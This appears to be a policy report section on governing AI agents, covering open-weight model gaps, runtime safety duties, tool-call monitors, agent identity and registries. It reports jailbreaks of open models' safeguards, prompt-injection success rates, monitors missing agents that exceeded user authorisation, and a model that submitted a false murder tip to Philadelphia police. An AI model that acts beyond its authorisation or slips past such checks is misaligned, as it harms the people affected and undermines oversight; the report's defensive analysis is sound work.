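Cloud computing is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google taking more than half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. But a runtime needs little computing power and can run on a laptop. The model needs far more, so controls at the cloud companies would mostly affect people who want to run a large model but don't own the hardware.

### What an evader gives up

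To avoid both the runtime companies and the model hosts, a person needs a free runtime and an open-weight model. This setup is somewhat less capable, because the best models are closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days what an evader loses by using an open-weight model instead of a closed one. It takes the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private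 models, but the public gap is the relevant one because an evader is choosing among available products.

The gap is wider for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model on hacking tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public, though Moonshot had deliberately weakened that model's hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found the earlier GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

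These estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public questions. If so, an index built on public tests would understate the gap.

The gap protects people only against misuse that needs the newest abilities. A scammer who writes to pensioners can probably use a model from last spring. For hacking, AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models before attackers get similar models without the same safeguards. That time may be short. A report listed among the findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before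 the fixes had reached users.

The safeguards built into open models don't hold up well either. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually did it after a few more attempts. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open models has been similar.

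An open model can even save money. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a long run of its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Those prices are for models run by a host, which could still monitor the customer. Someone who avoids hosts has to give up more capability, since the largest models don't fit on a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

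A plausible guess for displacement among attackers is 80%, and it could be higher for simple fraud when the gate is at the runtime or the host.

### When every layer has a way out

*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) is more pessimistic. It divides an AI system into six layers: the model's weights, its training, the computing power it runs on, the "harness" (roughly, the runtime), the agent's identity, and its ownership. Control of each layer can range from one company to nobody in particular. Weights may stay on a developer's servers or circulate as modified copies. Computing power may come from Amazon, a small computer on a desk, or an online market where anyone can rent out spare graphics cards. People can copy and alter an open-source runtime within hours.

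Hu and Rong's main claim is that partial decentralisation compounds. An agent can combine the least restricted option available at each layer, so no layer has to be completely beyond control. If a cloud company closes an account, the user can move the same open weights to a machine at home. They write of computing power: "It is sufficient that the option exists and is becoming cheaper." If a runtime adds a check, someone can publish a copy without it.

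If a chokepoint can be bypassed, the law can fail in two ways. Sometimes there is no one to hold responsible, as with an agent that has no traceable owner. In other cases the authorities know who is responsible, but that person can no longer stop the system. An example of the second is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A Dutch court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024, but the code kept running.

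This explains why several gates can fail together, since the same person can avoid all of them. But it shows only that people can bypass the gates, and the formula depends on how many do. Hu and Rong also cite research showing that American sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its transaction volume. The sanctions couldn't change the code, but intermediaries that people used to reach it complied. A regulator who wanted less money laundering might well have considered this a success, provided the money didn't move to another mixer.

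Their other example, China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, is less encouraging because much of the activity moved to other countries. Miners had expensive machines that they could ship abroad and a strong reason to keep them running. Professional criminals who use agents are probably more like these miners than like casual Tornado Cash users, and they have even less equipment to move.

Hu and Rong still want to control agents, through rules built into the underlying systems. For example, an agent without a verifiable identifier couldn't obtain computing power. This would put the burden on a smaller group of people who can still be found, such as makers of specialised chips and maintainers of blockchains. In effect, Hu and Rong are looking for chokepoints further down. They acknowledge that agents could move to more permissive blockchains, so these chokepoints would need the same test as any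 other.

### The pull of the convenient route

The best reply to this pessimism is that most people don't try to bypass a chokepoint. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active OpenAI Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Few of these new users are likely to build their own runtime just to avoid confirming a payment in a hosted one. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people, including its author, still pay for the most intelligent closed model even though open models have improved.

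A chokepoint that can be bypassed can therefore still change typical behaviour a good deal. If the main hosted runtimes all had to ask the user for confirmation before an agent deleted files or sent money to a new recipient, many accidents would be avoided, even though anyone could download a runtime that didn't ask. The 30% displacement figure for careless use may even be too high, because someone who has just avoided paying a fake invoice doesn't want to pay it another way.

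Convenience can also work against the regulator. The rapid rise of Codex shows that developers will switch to a tool they prefer, so a rule that bound only the market leader might mostly help its rivals. The rule would have to cover every hosted runtime that is about as easy to use. If the checks interrupted people constantly, someone would package a free runtime and an open-weight model into a single download, and anyone who can install an app could avoid the checks. Because a rule can create demand for tools that bypass it, a regulator should measure displacement again every year or so.

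An attacker who hijacks other people's agents can't move them to another runtime, but can look for victims whose runtimes are unprotected. Fewer people will use unprotected runtimes if the protected ones are also the easiest to install.

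## Writing safety duties for agent runtimes and connectors

Because most people keep to the convenient runtimes, the safety of ordinary agents depends heavily on what those runtimes do by default. Governments have begun to give advice about this. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly published guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance covers five areas of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

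A statute would have to turn concerns like these into duties an inspector can test. The main candidates are narrow permissions, a check on each tool call, human approval for certain actions, tamper-evident logs, limits on spending and speed, and a working stop function.

### Six duties and who can carry them out

Engineers use the term "least privilege" for the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. An agent booking a flight needs to read its user's calendar and make a purchase, but it has no reason to delete appointments. The runtime's operator knows the task, so it should have the duty to grant permissions for each task and withdraw them afterwards. The connector should offer reading, writing and deleting as separate permissions, since a runtime can't grant narrower permissions than the connector offers. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the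 permissions an agent held with those it used.

Users often undo narrow permissions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created standing permissions for shell commands by June 2026, many of them broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A duty that covered only default settings would not protect these users, so a drafter might also require broad permissions to expire.

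To check each tool call, a runtime must hold the call and compare it with a set of rules before carrying it out or refusing it. A connector can do the same for its own service, but only with rules that don't depend on the user's instruction, such as a ban on purchases above $1,000. As *guardscope* (2026) points out, a check can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it runs. Regulations should therefore require a coverage test, in which an inspector has an agent perform a standard set of actions and counts how many reach the check.

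A duty of human approval would forbid the runtime from performing listed actions, such as paying a new recipient or deleting files, until the user agrees. The connector usually cannot reach the user, but it could refuse a listed action that arrives without a record of approval. The runtime would show compliance by recording what the user saw, what they answered and when.

A log is tamper-evident if later changes to it are detectable. The usual method gives each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry makes the later hashes wrong. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, recommends such logs as evidence of the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Each entry would record the agent, its action, the decision to allow or refuse the action, and the evidence behind the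 decision.

The post, whose author promotes a tool of this kind, is too optimistic in adding that the method needs no trusted third party. A company with the only copy of the log could change an entry and recompute every hash after it, so a rule should make the company deposit its latest hash with an outsider, perhaps daily. Connectors should keep logs too. If a call appears in the connector's log but not in the runtime's, the runtime's log is probably incomplete.

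Limits on spending and the number of calls are the easiest duties to write, because an inspector can test them by trying to exceed them. They suit connectors well, because a connector can count requests without interpreting them. But an agent that may spend $500 through each of four connectors can spend $2,000, and only the runtime, or perhaps the user's bank, can enforce a limit on the total.

To stop an agent, the runtime must cancel pending calls, withdraw the agent's credentials, and halt any other agents that the agent has started. A connector can cut off a runtime, but the agent may still have access to other services. Claude Code performs a version of this duty automatically. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent must turn to a human after its checks refuse three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the program ends if it cannot ask one. A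 regulator could require shutdown drills and time them. The drills should include tasks interrupted halfway, since an agent that stops in the middle of moving a customer's records may do more damage than one that finishes.

### What companies already sell

The technical basis for most of these duties already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI during inference, when people use a trained model. Monitoring mechanisms record what a system does, verification mechanisms give a reason to trust those records, and enforcement mechanisms restrict the system.

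The ratings have four levels. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider has its technical basis in production, and "near-term" if the technology exists but needs roughly two or three years of integration. It "requires R&D" if key components are missing and may take five to ten years to develop, and it is "speculative" if it exists only as an academic concept. The evidence for the ratings was mainly the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in May 2026, with a lighter survey of Amazon's.

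| Group | Mechanism | What it does | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Usage accounting | Meters the text each request processes | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Workload classification | Infers the type of task from which parts of the model are active | Near-term |
| Monitoring | Cache and reasoning accounting | Separates computing spent on reasoning from computing spent on the answer | Deployable |
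| Monitoring | Distributed-inference monitoring | Tracks which region served a request | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Account identity and request tracing | Links requests to a customer | Deployable |
| Monitoring | Power and cost monitoring | Measures the energy and cost of each request | Speculative |
| Verification | Secure-hardware attestation | Shows that a model ran in a protected part of a machine | Near-term |
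| Verification | Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove which model produced an output without revealing the model | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Output certificates | Tie each output to its input, model and hardware | Requires R&D |
| Verification | Tool-call signing | Shows whether anyone has altered a tool call or an agent's record | Deployable |
| Verification | Capability-evaluation reporting | Reports the results of tests on a model | Deployable |
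| Verification | Retrieval provenance | Logs which documents an answer drew on | Deployable |
| Verification | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Exposes a model's written reasoning | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Licensing and access control | Limits which customers can use a model | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Output filtering | Blocks or changes harmful outputs | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Jurisdiction limits | Restrict where a model runs | Deployable |
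| Enforcement | Rate limits | Cap each customer's use | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Action permissions | Apply written rules to an agent's actions | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Tool authorisation and sandboxing | Isolate the tools an agent runs | Deployable |
| Enforcement | Off-switch | Suspends or ends a deployment | Deployable |

Fifteen of the twenty measures can be deployed now, including rate limits, action permissions, sandboxing and the off-switch, which are close to the duties a runtime law would impose. But a regulator would often need more than providers currently offer. Anthropic and Google sign parts of an agent's record so that their own systems can detect changes, but this gives outsiders no independent proof that the record is unaltered. OpenAI offers a ready-made sandbox, while the other providers mostly leave customers to build one. Reports of capability tests depend on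 the developer's honesty, and OpenAI had scheduled its testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

Ansari also assesses whom each mechanism would work against, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer of a model, the deployer who runs a service with it, the user, and the "fine-tuner" who retrains the model. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against users of low capability, six against those of medium capability, and three against those of high capability. All seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate against a low-capability deployer, which is encouraging for a law aimed at ordinary businesses.

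Seventeen of the twenty measures are inadequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state, and the other three (hardware attestation, tool-call signing and rate limits) are only partly effective. Most fail because a state can run models on its own machines, where no provider's controls apply. Ansari counts rate limits as partly effective because even this deployer must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but that seems generous for a state with its own data centres. Defence against foreign governments is therefore a poor justification for runtime duties.

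Ansari marks the enforcement mechanisms down for fine-tuners because retraining a model can remove the safeguards inside it. But a control in a runtime that the fine-tuner doesn't operate can survive the retraining, so these results are more favourable to runtime duties than they first appear.

Ansari argues that domestic law can regulate directly through seven mechanisms, including rate limits and the off-switch. Ansari gives action permissions and sandboxing only a supporting role, because platforms can configure them more easily than legislators can describe them. A statute might therefore set a maximum time for stopping an agent but leave the detailed permissions to the runtime company.

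Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person re-rated seven mechanisms chosen at random. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step stricter on the other two, tool-call signing and chain-of-thought monitoring. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. It is 0.74 when weighted to penalise near misses only lightly, and 0.53 unweighted. With so few mechanisms, changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13.

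Nobody re-rated the judgments about adversaries, including the one about states, so they are one informed person's opinion. Ansari confirmed the providers' features by keyword search without reading the documentation in full, but the count of fifteen is probably a fair guide to what large providers sell. The ratings don't cover open-weight models on private machines.

### How well checks on tool calls work

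*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that a runtime applies while an agent works. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent, substitute another action, or make the model reconsider.

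Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, thirty in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers report that the system stopped over 90% of unsafe programs, which seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless, so about one alarm in six was false even though every instruction was risky.

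For an agent that controls a robot, the rules cut the rate of hazardous outcomes to zero in all ten categories, from a high of 79% in one category. The share of safe tasks the agent completed also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the tests' own descriptions of the risks, so these results apply to rule writers who know the dangers in advance. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules after seeing a tenth of the examples, and those rules caught 87.26% of the remaining risky code. For the robot, 95.56% of the alarms from o1's rules were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the risky cases. Given a vague requirement about unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant. Companies may well respond to a vague statute with similarly broad bans.

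Delay is rarely a good objection to such checks. Wang and colleagues' conditions took one to three milliseconds to evaluate, in runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds in a very small test, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median of 0.72 milliseconds at the agent's end with 32 agents working at once. *VIGIL* (2026) reports 4.38 seconds for a whole run, of which the check itself took 0.27 seconds. One call to a language model to translate instructions into formal rules took 92.5% of the run, and a company could store the result.

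Checks needn't make agents less useful either. In simulated customer-service work, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found that agents succeeded about as often when the system refused their forbidden actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks could raise success rates by preventing mistakes that silently corrupted a database and made the task impossible to finish. The checks in *ToolGuardian* (2026) got all 20 scenarios right, but that result deserves more suspicion because the scenarios and the rules were designed together.

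Much of this work uses deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same input. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared checks before and after the fact on 2,975 tool calls and found that every decision matched. An inspector could therefore rerun a company's rules on its logs to confirm that it had applied them. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, consider determinism essential because an auditor can't reproduce a decision without it.

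Claude Code's "auto mode" instead uses a language model to judge actions that fixed rules don't already allow. A fast filter runs first, followed by slower reasoning about whatever it flags. The judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A statute that required deterministic checks might rule this out, though a regulator could instead accept a record of the judging model's version, input and output.

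In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test, focused on ambiguous requests, in which an earlier version did much worse, missing 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios and blocking 19.8% of safe ones.

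Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without a runtime check and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic check, so the check cut successful attacks by about 70%. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts without any check. Anthropic was comparing itself with a competitor, and OpenAI has since updated its check. Still, the choice of model made a larger difference than the runtime check, which is evidence against relying on runtime duties alone. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* points out that attackers can exploit even a good model through a badly configured runtime or an overly permissive tool.

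### Ten million tool calls a day

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a runtime company handles 10 million tool calls a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its check detects 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

harmful calls = 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

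The company receives about 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90, or 0.9%, are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 105 people working eight-hour days. Detecting every harmful call would raise the share of real alerts only to 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut false alarms to about nine per million calls. With the error rates Anthropic measured on real calls (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), the company would receive about 40,000 alerts a day, of which 83 would be real.

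If the law requires blocking, the runtime will refuse about 10,000 legitimate actions a day to stop 90 harmful ones. That may be acceptable when a refusal does little harm. In Claude Code, the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm only means one retry. A refused rent payment is more serious, and a company facing thousands of complaints would be tempted to loosen the check.

Under a "log and limit" law, the runtime records a flagged call, lets it through, and restricts the agent when flags accumulate. Suppose the 10 million calls come from 100,000 tasks of 100 calls each, and an agent has to stop at its third flag. If false alarms were independent, about 9,500 harmless tasks a day would receive at least one flag, but only about 15 would receive three. The real number would be higher, because a legitimate security tester may set off the same rule repeatedly. The drawback is that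 a single large fraudulent transfer would go through even if it were flagged.

A sensible rule would block flagged actions that nobody can reverse, and log and limit the rest. Only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to Anthropic figures from February 2026 relayed by the software vendor Cosmic. At that rate, 80,000 of the 10 million calls would be irreversible, and the check would wrongly block about 80 a day. If half of the 100 harmful calls were irreversible, it would also block 45 of those 50, and more than a third of all blocks would be justified. Under a similar rule in Claude Code, auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users who want to do so must leave that mode or run the command themselves.

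### Asking the user first

A law could instead make the runtime ask the user about every doubtful action, but people review requests poorly when they get many of them. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

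Anthropic was making a case for its automatic check, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But they had no more at stake early in a session than late, so carelessness about other people's code doesn't explain the decline.

Real users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Approval seems to work better when people understand what they are judging and aren't asked too often. A statute should therefore require approval for only a short list of actions and allow one approval to cover a defined plan, such as spending up to $900 on a flight to Lisbon. A record of approvals doesn't show that anyone read the requests, but an inspector could test this by planting a few dangerous ones, as Anthropic did.

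### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An agent that reads a customer database and then emails another company may leak the customers' data, even though neither step is wrong on its own. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations organisations care about are typically of this kind, and that inspecting any single step cannot reveal them. This is a serious objection to any duty that a company can satisfy by checking tool calls one at a time.

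They respond with rules about sequences of steps. Each rule uses the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step, and facts shared across all of the organisation's agents to estimate the probability that the proposed step would break the rule. One rule stops a high-risk agent from acting outside the organisation unless its earlier steps include a human approval. Another gives an outgoing message a higher score if the agent has read more sensitive data. For most rules, the runtime can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether anyone has given approval, instead of rereading the whole history each time.

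Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores as follows, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities from the separate rules:

combined probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two rules with scores of 20% and 50% give a combined score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. This formula is correct only if the rules are independent. Ten overlapping rules that each score the same suspicious email at 10% would produce 65%, although they may all reflect the same reason for suspicion. A company that kept adding such rules would block more and more without any new evidence. The framework is also untested, because the paper has no implementation or experiments.

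Sequence rules belong to the runtime, though a statute could require it to attach a warning label to a request it sends to a connector. Some rules need records from several agents. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a bank's advisory agent reads confidential information about a deal and then delegates a task to the bank's trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, and only someone with both agents' records could notice the problem. An operator can therefore apply these rules only to activity that its own records cover.

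They can also produce many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites work in which monitors that examined recorded runs caught most attacks but raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. That rate is closer to Anthropic's 0.4% than it looks, because a check that wrongly flags 0.4% of calls will flag at least one call in about a third of 100-call runs. But 29.3% is still far too high for a rule that ends the task at the first alarm. A suspicious sequence better justifies logging and tighter limits, with a block only before an irreversible step.

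In a reply to *Article 14 at runtime*, Remy Wehrung asks why anyone would give an agent permission to read, export and delete data. Some tasks need such combinations, so runtime companies can't always avoid them. When a task doesn't require exporting data, withholding that permission takes less work than trying to recognise every sequence of actions that might end in a leak, and it causes no false alarms.

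## Writing duties for identity providers and agent registries

A runtime can restrict its own agents, but the bank or shop an agent deals with can't see those restrictions. It sees only a credential, and has to judge from that whether the agent acts for the person the credential names. Identity providers issue these credentials, and several proposals would add a registry that records who is responsible for each agent.

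### From a bakery to its bank

Suppose a bakery owner tells her agent to pay four suppliers' invoices totaling $1,900. If she gave the agent her banking password, it could do anything she can do, and the bank could not tell its actions from hers. Most online services avoid this with OAuth, an open standard for delegating access. The bank's identity provider issues the agent a token once the owner approves.

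The token names the baker and the agent's software. Its scope lists what it permits, in this case payments of up to $2,000 in total. It also has an expiry time, perhaps an hour away. The provider can revoke the token sooner, but this takes effect at once only if the bank checks with the provider every time someone uses the token. Many services save time by checking only the provider's signature and the expiry time, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires.

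The baker's agent starts a sub-agent for each invoice and gives each one a copy of the token. One invoice is forged and lists a swindler's account number, and the sub-agent handling it pays the swindler $700. The bank's records show that the baker's agent made a payment within its scope before the token expired.

At several points along this route, it can become hard to tell who is responsible. The token didn't specify which suppliers the baker meant, and only the runtime has that instruction. The bank can't tell which sub-agent made the payment, because all four used the same token. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, points out that an OAuth token can't link sub-agents to the agent that created them, or connect what one agent does at several services. If a separate invoice-processing company runs the sub-agent, the best evidence of what went wrong is in that company's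 logs, and the bank has never dealt with the company.

Even a complete technical record would leave legal questions open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The token would look the same whether the owner or an apprentice using the owner's computer had clicked "approve".

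Some of this can be fixed. Token Exchange, an OAuth extension published in 2020, lets an agent trade its token for a new one that names both the baker and the sub-agent. The new token can also list earlier agents in the chain, although under the standard, the bank should treat those as information only. A statute could require identity providers to support these exchanges and to ensure that a sub-agent's token permits no more, and lasts no longer, than the one it came from.

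Without the limit on duration, an agent and ten successors could each get a new one-hour token just before the previous one expired, and the baker's one-hour approval would last almost eleven hours. Revoking her original token should also cancel every token derived from it. An inspector could test this by building a chain of sub-agents, revoking the first token and timing how long the last one keeps working.

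### Identifiers, certificates and capital

A token is usually good at one service only. The proposals for agent registries aim at something that strangers could recognise anywhere.

Chan and colleagues distinguish identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding means verifying who a person or company is and linking an agent to them, as a registry links a car to its owner. The link need not be public. Certification means making claims about an agent that others can check, such as which tools it can reach or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. The owner's identity and any certificates can be attached to it.

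Binding is the best candidate for a legal duty, because banks already have to verify their customers. Certification is a weaker candidate, because nobody can yet promise much about how an agent will behave, and certifiers can be lax. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A regulator would do well to require certificates only for facts that an outsider can verify, such as which company operates the runtime.

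Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies. An agent's owner signs up with a third-party registry, which issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a licence plate, it means little to those who see it, but the registry can trace it to a legal person. (In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so services can't combine their records by comparing identifiers.) The registry can also keep a profile of the agent that lists its models, the tests run on them, the person or company it acts for and the limits of its authority. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive parts and disclose them only through due process of law, after the agent had caused harm.

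A shop in this design may ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues see it as an advantage that the design needs no new law or government body. But optional checking is a weak safety measure, because a swindler would take an unregistered agent to the shops that don't check, and a shop that profits from every sale has little reason to be strict. Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that agents might have to provide more information before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. A legislator could require the providers of those services to refuse agents that don't supply it, and leave checks optional everywhere else.

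The statute would also have to define who may see a registry record, and how quickly. Requiring a court order to learn an owner's name seems right, but agents can act much faster than courts. One solution is to let a bank report an agent's identifier to the registry, which would suspend it within minutes. A judge would decide later whether anyone may learn the owner's name.

Registration helps less when an agent's actions cannot be usefully traced to an accountable person or company, perhaps because the owner has died, lives in North Korea or hides behind an empty shell company. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (soniafpearson) explores, without recommending, a requirement that such agents register and hold capital that a court could seize. Its enforcement rule, taken from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, is that every provider that complies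 with the law may refuse to serve an unregistered agent, which she compares to a ship without a flag. Sellers of computing power are the natural place to start, since no agent can run without it. Blycha and colleagues also want organisations to admit only registered agents.

The essay concedes that some providers won't comply, and that some agents will run on privately owned machines, use stolen credentials or keep their money in cryptocurrency. The system would mainly catch agents that were already mostly law-abiding. Requiring agents to post capital in order to register also creates a paradox. Unless somebody lends an agent the money, it must already have earned some while unregistered, which the system was supposed to prevent.

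Like a fine, capital also deters only up to the amount a court can seize. An agent that has posted $10,000 and might do $1 million of damage risks a loss equal to 1% of that damage. It is unclear whether the loss would fall on whatever made the decision, because an agent is a changing combination of model, code and context, and it might abandon the legal identity that held the money.

A regulator can avoid most of these puzzles for now, because most agents presumably still have an owner. The essay quotes another of Rajagopalan's proposals, under which the responsible party must show financial backing in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do before the agent may hold a wallet or make transactions. This is similar to compulsory car insurance and looks much more practical than requiring the agent itself to be wealthy.

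### Official steps in China and elsewhere

China has moved towards an official registry, though less far than some headlines suggest. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other authorities issued "implementation opinions" on agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the authorities plan to build a national registration platform that assigns digital IDs, but Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document guidelines.

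The text supports Xinhua's description. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it says the authorities are to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" that would manage digital identities and list what each agent can do. It sets no penalties and no registration deadline. The opinions also call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take alone, which in practice would require well-defined scopes.

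The language is firmer for sensitive sectors and key industries, where regulators will decide which uses to permit and apply filing requirements, testing and recalls. Even there, the opinions rely on other laws and standards to make these measures binding. For entertainment and office work, the preferred approach is self-assessment and rules set by platforms. The document therefore probably doesn't require a Chinese travel assistant to register anywhere, while a hospital's diagnostic agent may have to file under other rules.

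China's national standards series GB/Z 185-2026, which more than 70 companies helped write, describes how agent registration could work. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), a registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code, and issues credentials that the service can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. But a news report, Sina's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), describes these as guiding standards, so the requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow them.

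In November, 20 organisations, among them Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a "self-discipline convention" that includes verification and trust systems for agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The convention is also voluntary, but if the largest platforms required registration, developers who wanted to reach their users would have little choice but to register.

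A bill in the US Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would create a federal registry. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST's technical guidance is usually voluntary for private companies.

Much of the detail will probably come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. At its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, engineers discussed agents in the working groups on OAuth and software workload identity, and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that people working on OAuth have not always been precise about whether an identifier belongs to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. This imprecision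 did little harm when the software was a calendar app. In the bakery's case, the distinction determines whether the bank can suspend one faulty sub-agent or has to cut off every customer who uses the same product.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*,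 2026).

If the form had arrived with a registered identifier, the police could have known on the first day that software had sent it and asked the registry to contact whoever was responsible, instead of having to wait for Anthropic to find and report the problem. They could also have set their website to reject all tips from agents, which would have blocked this one.

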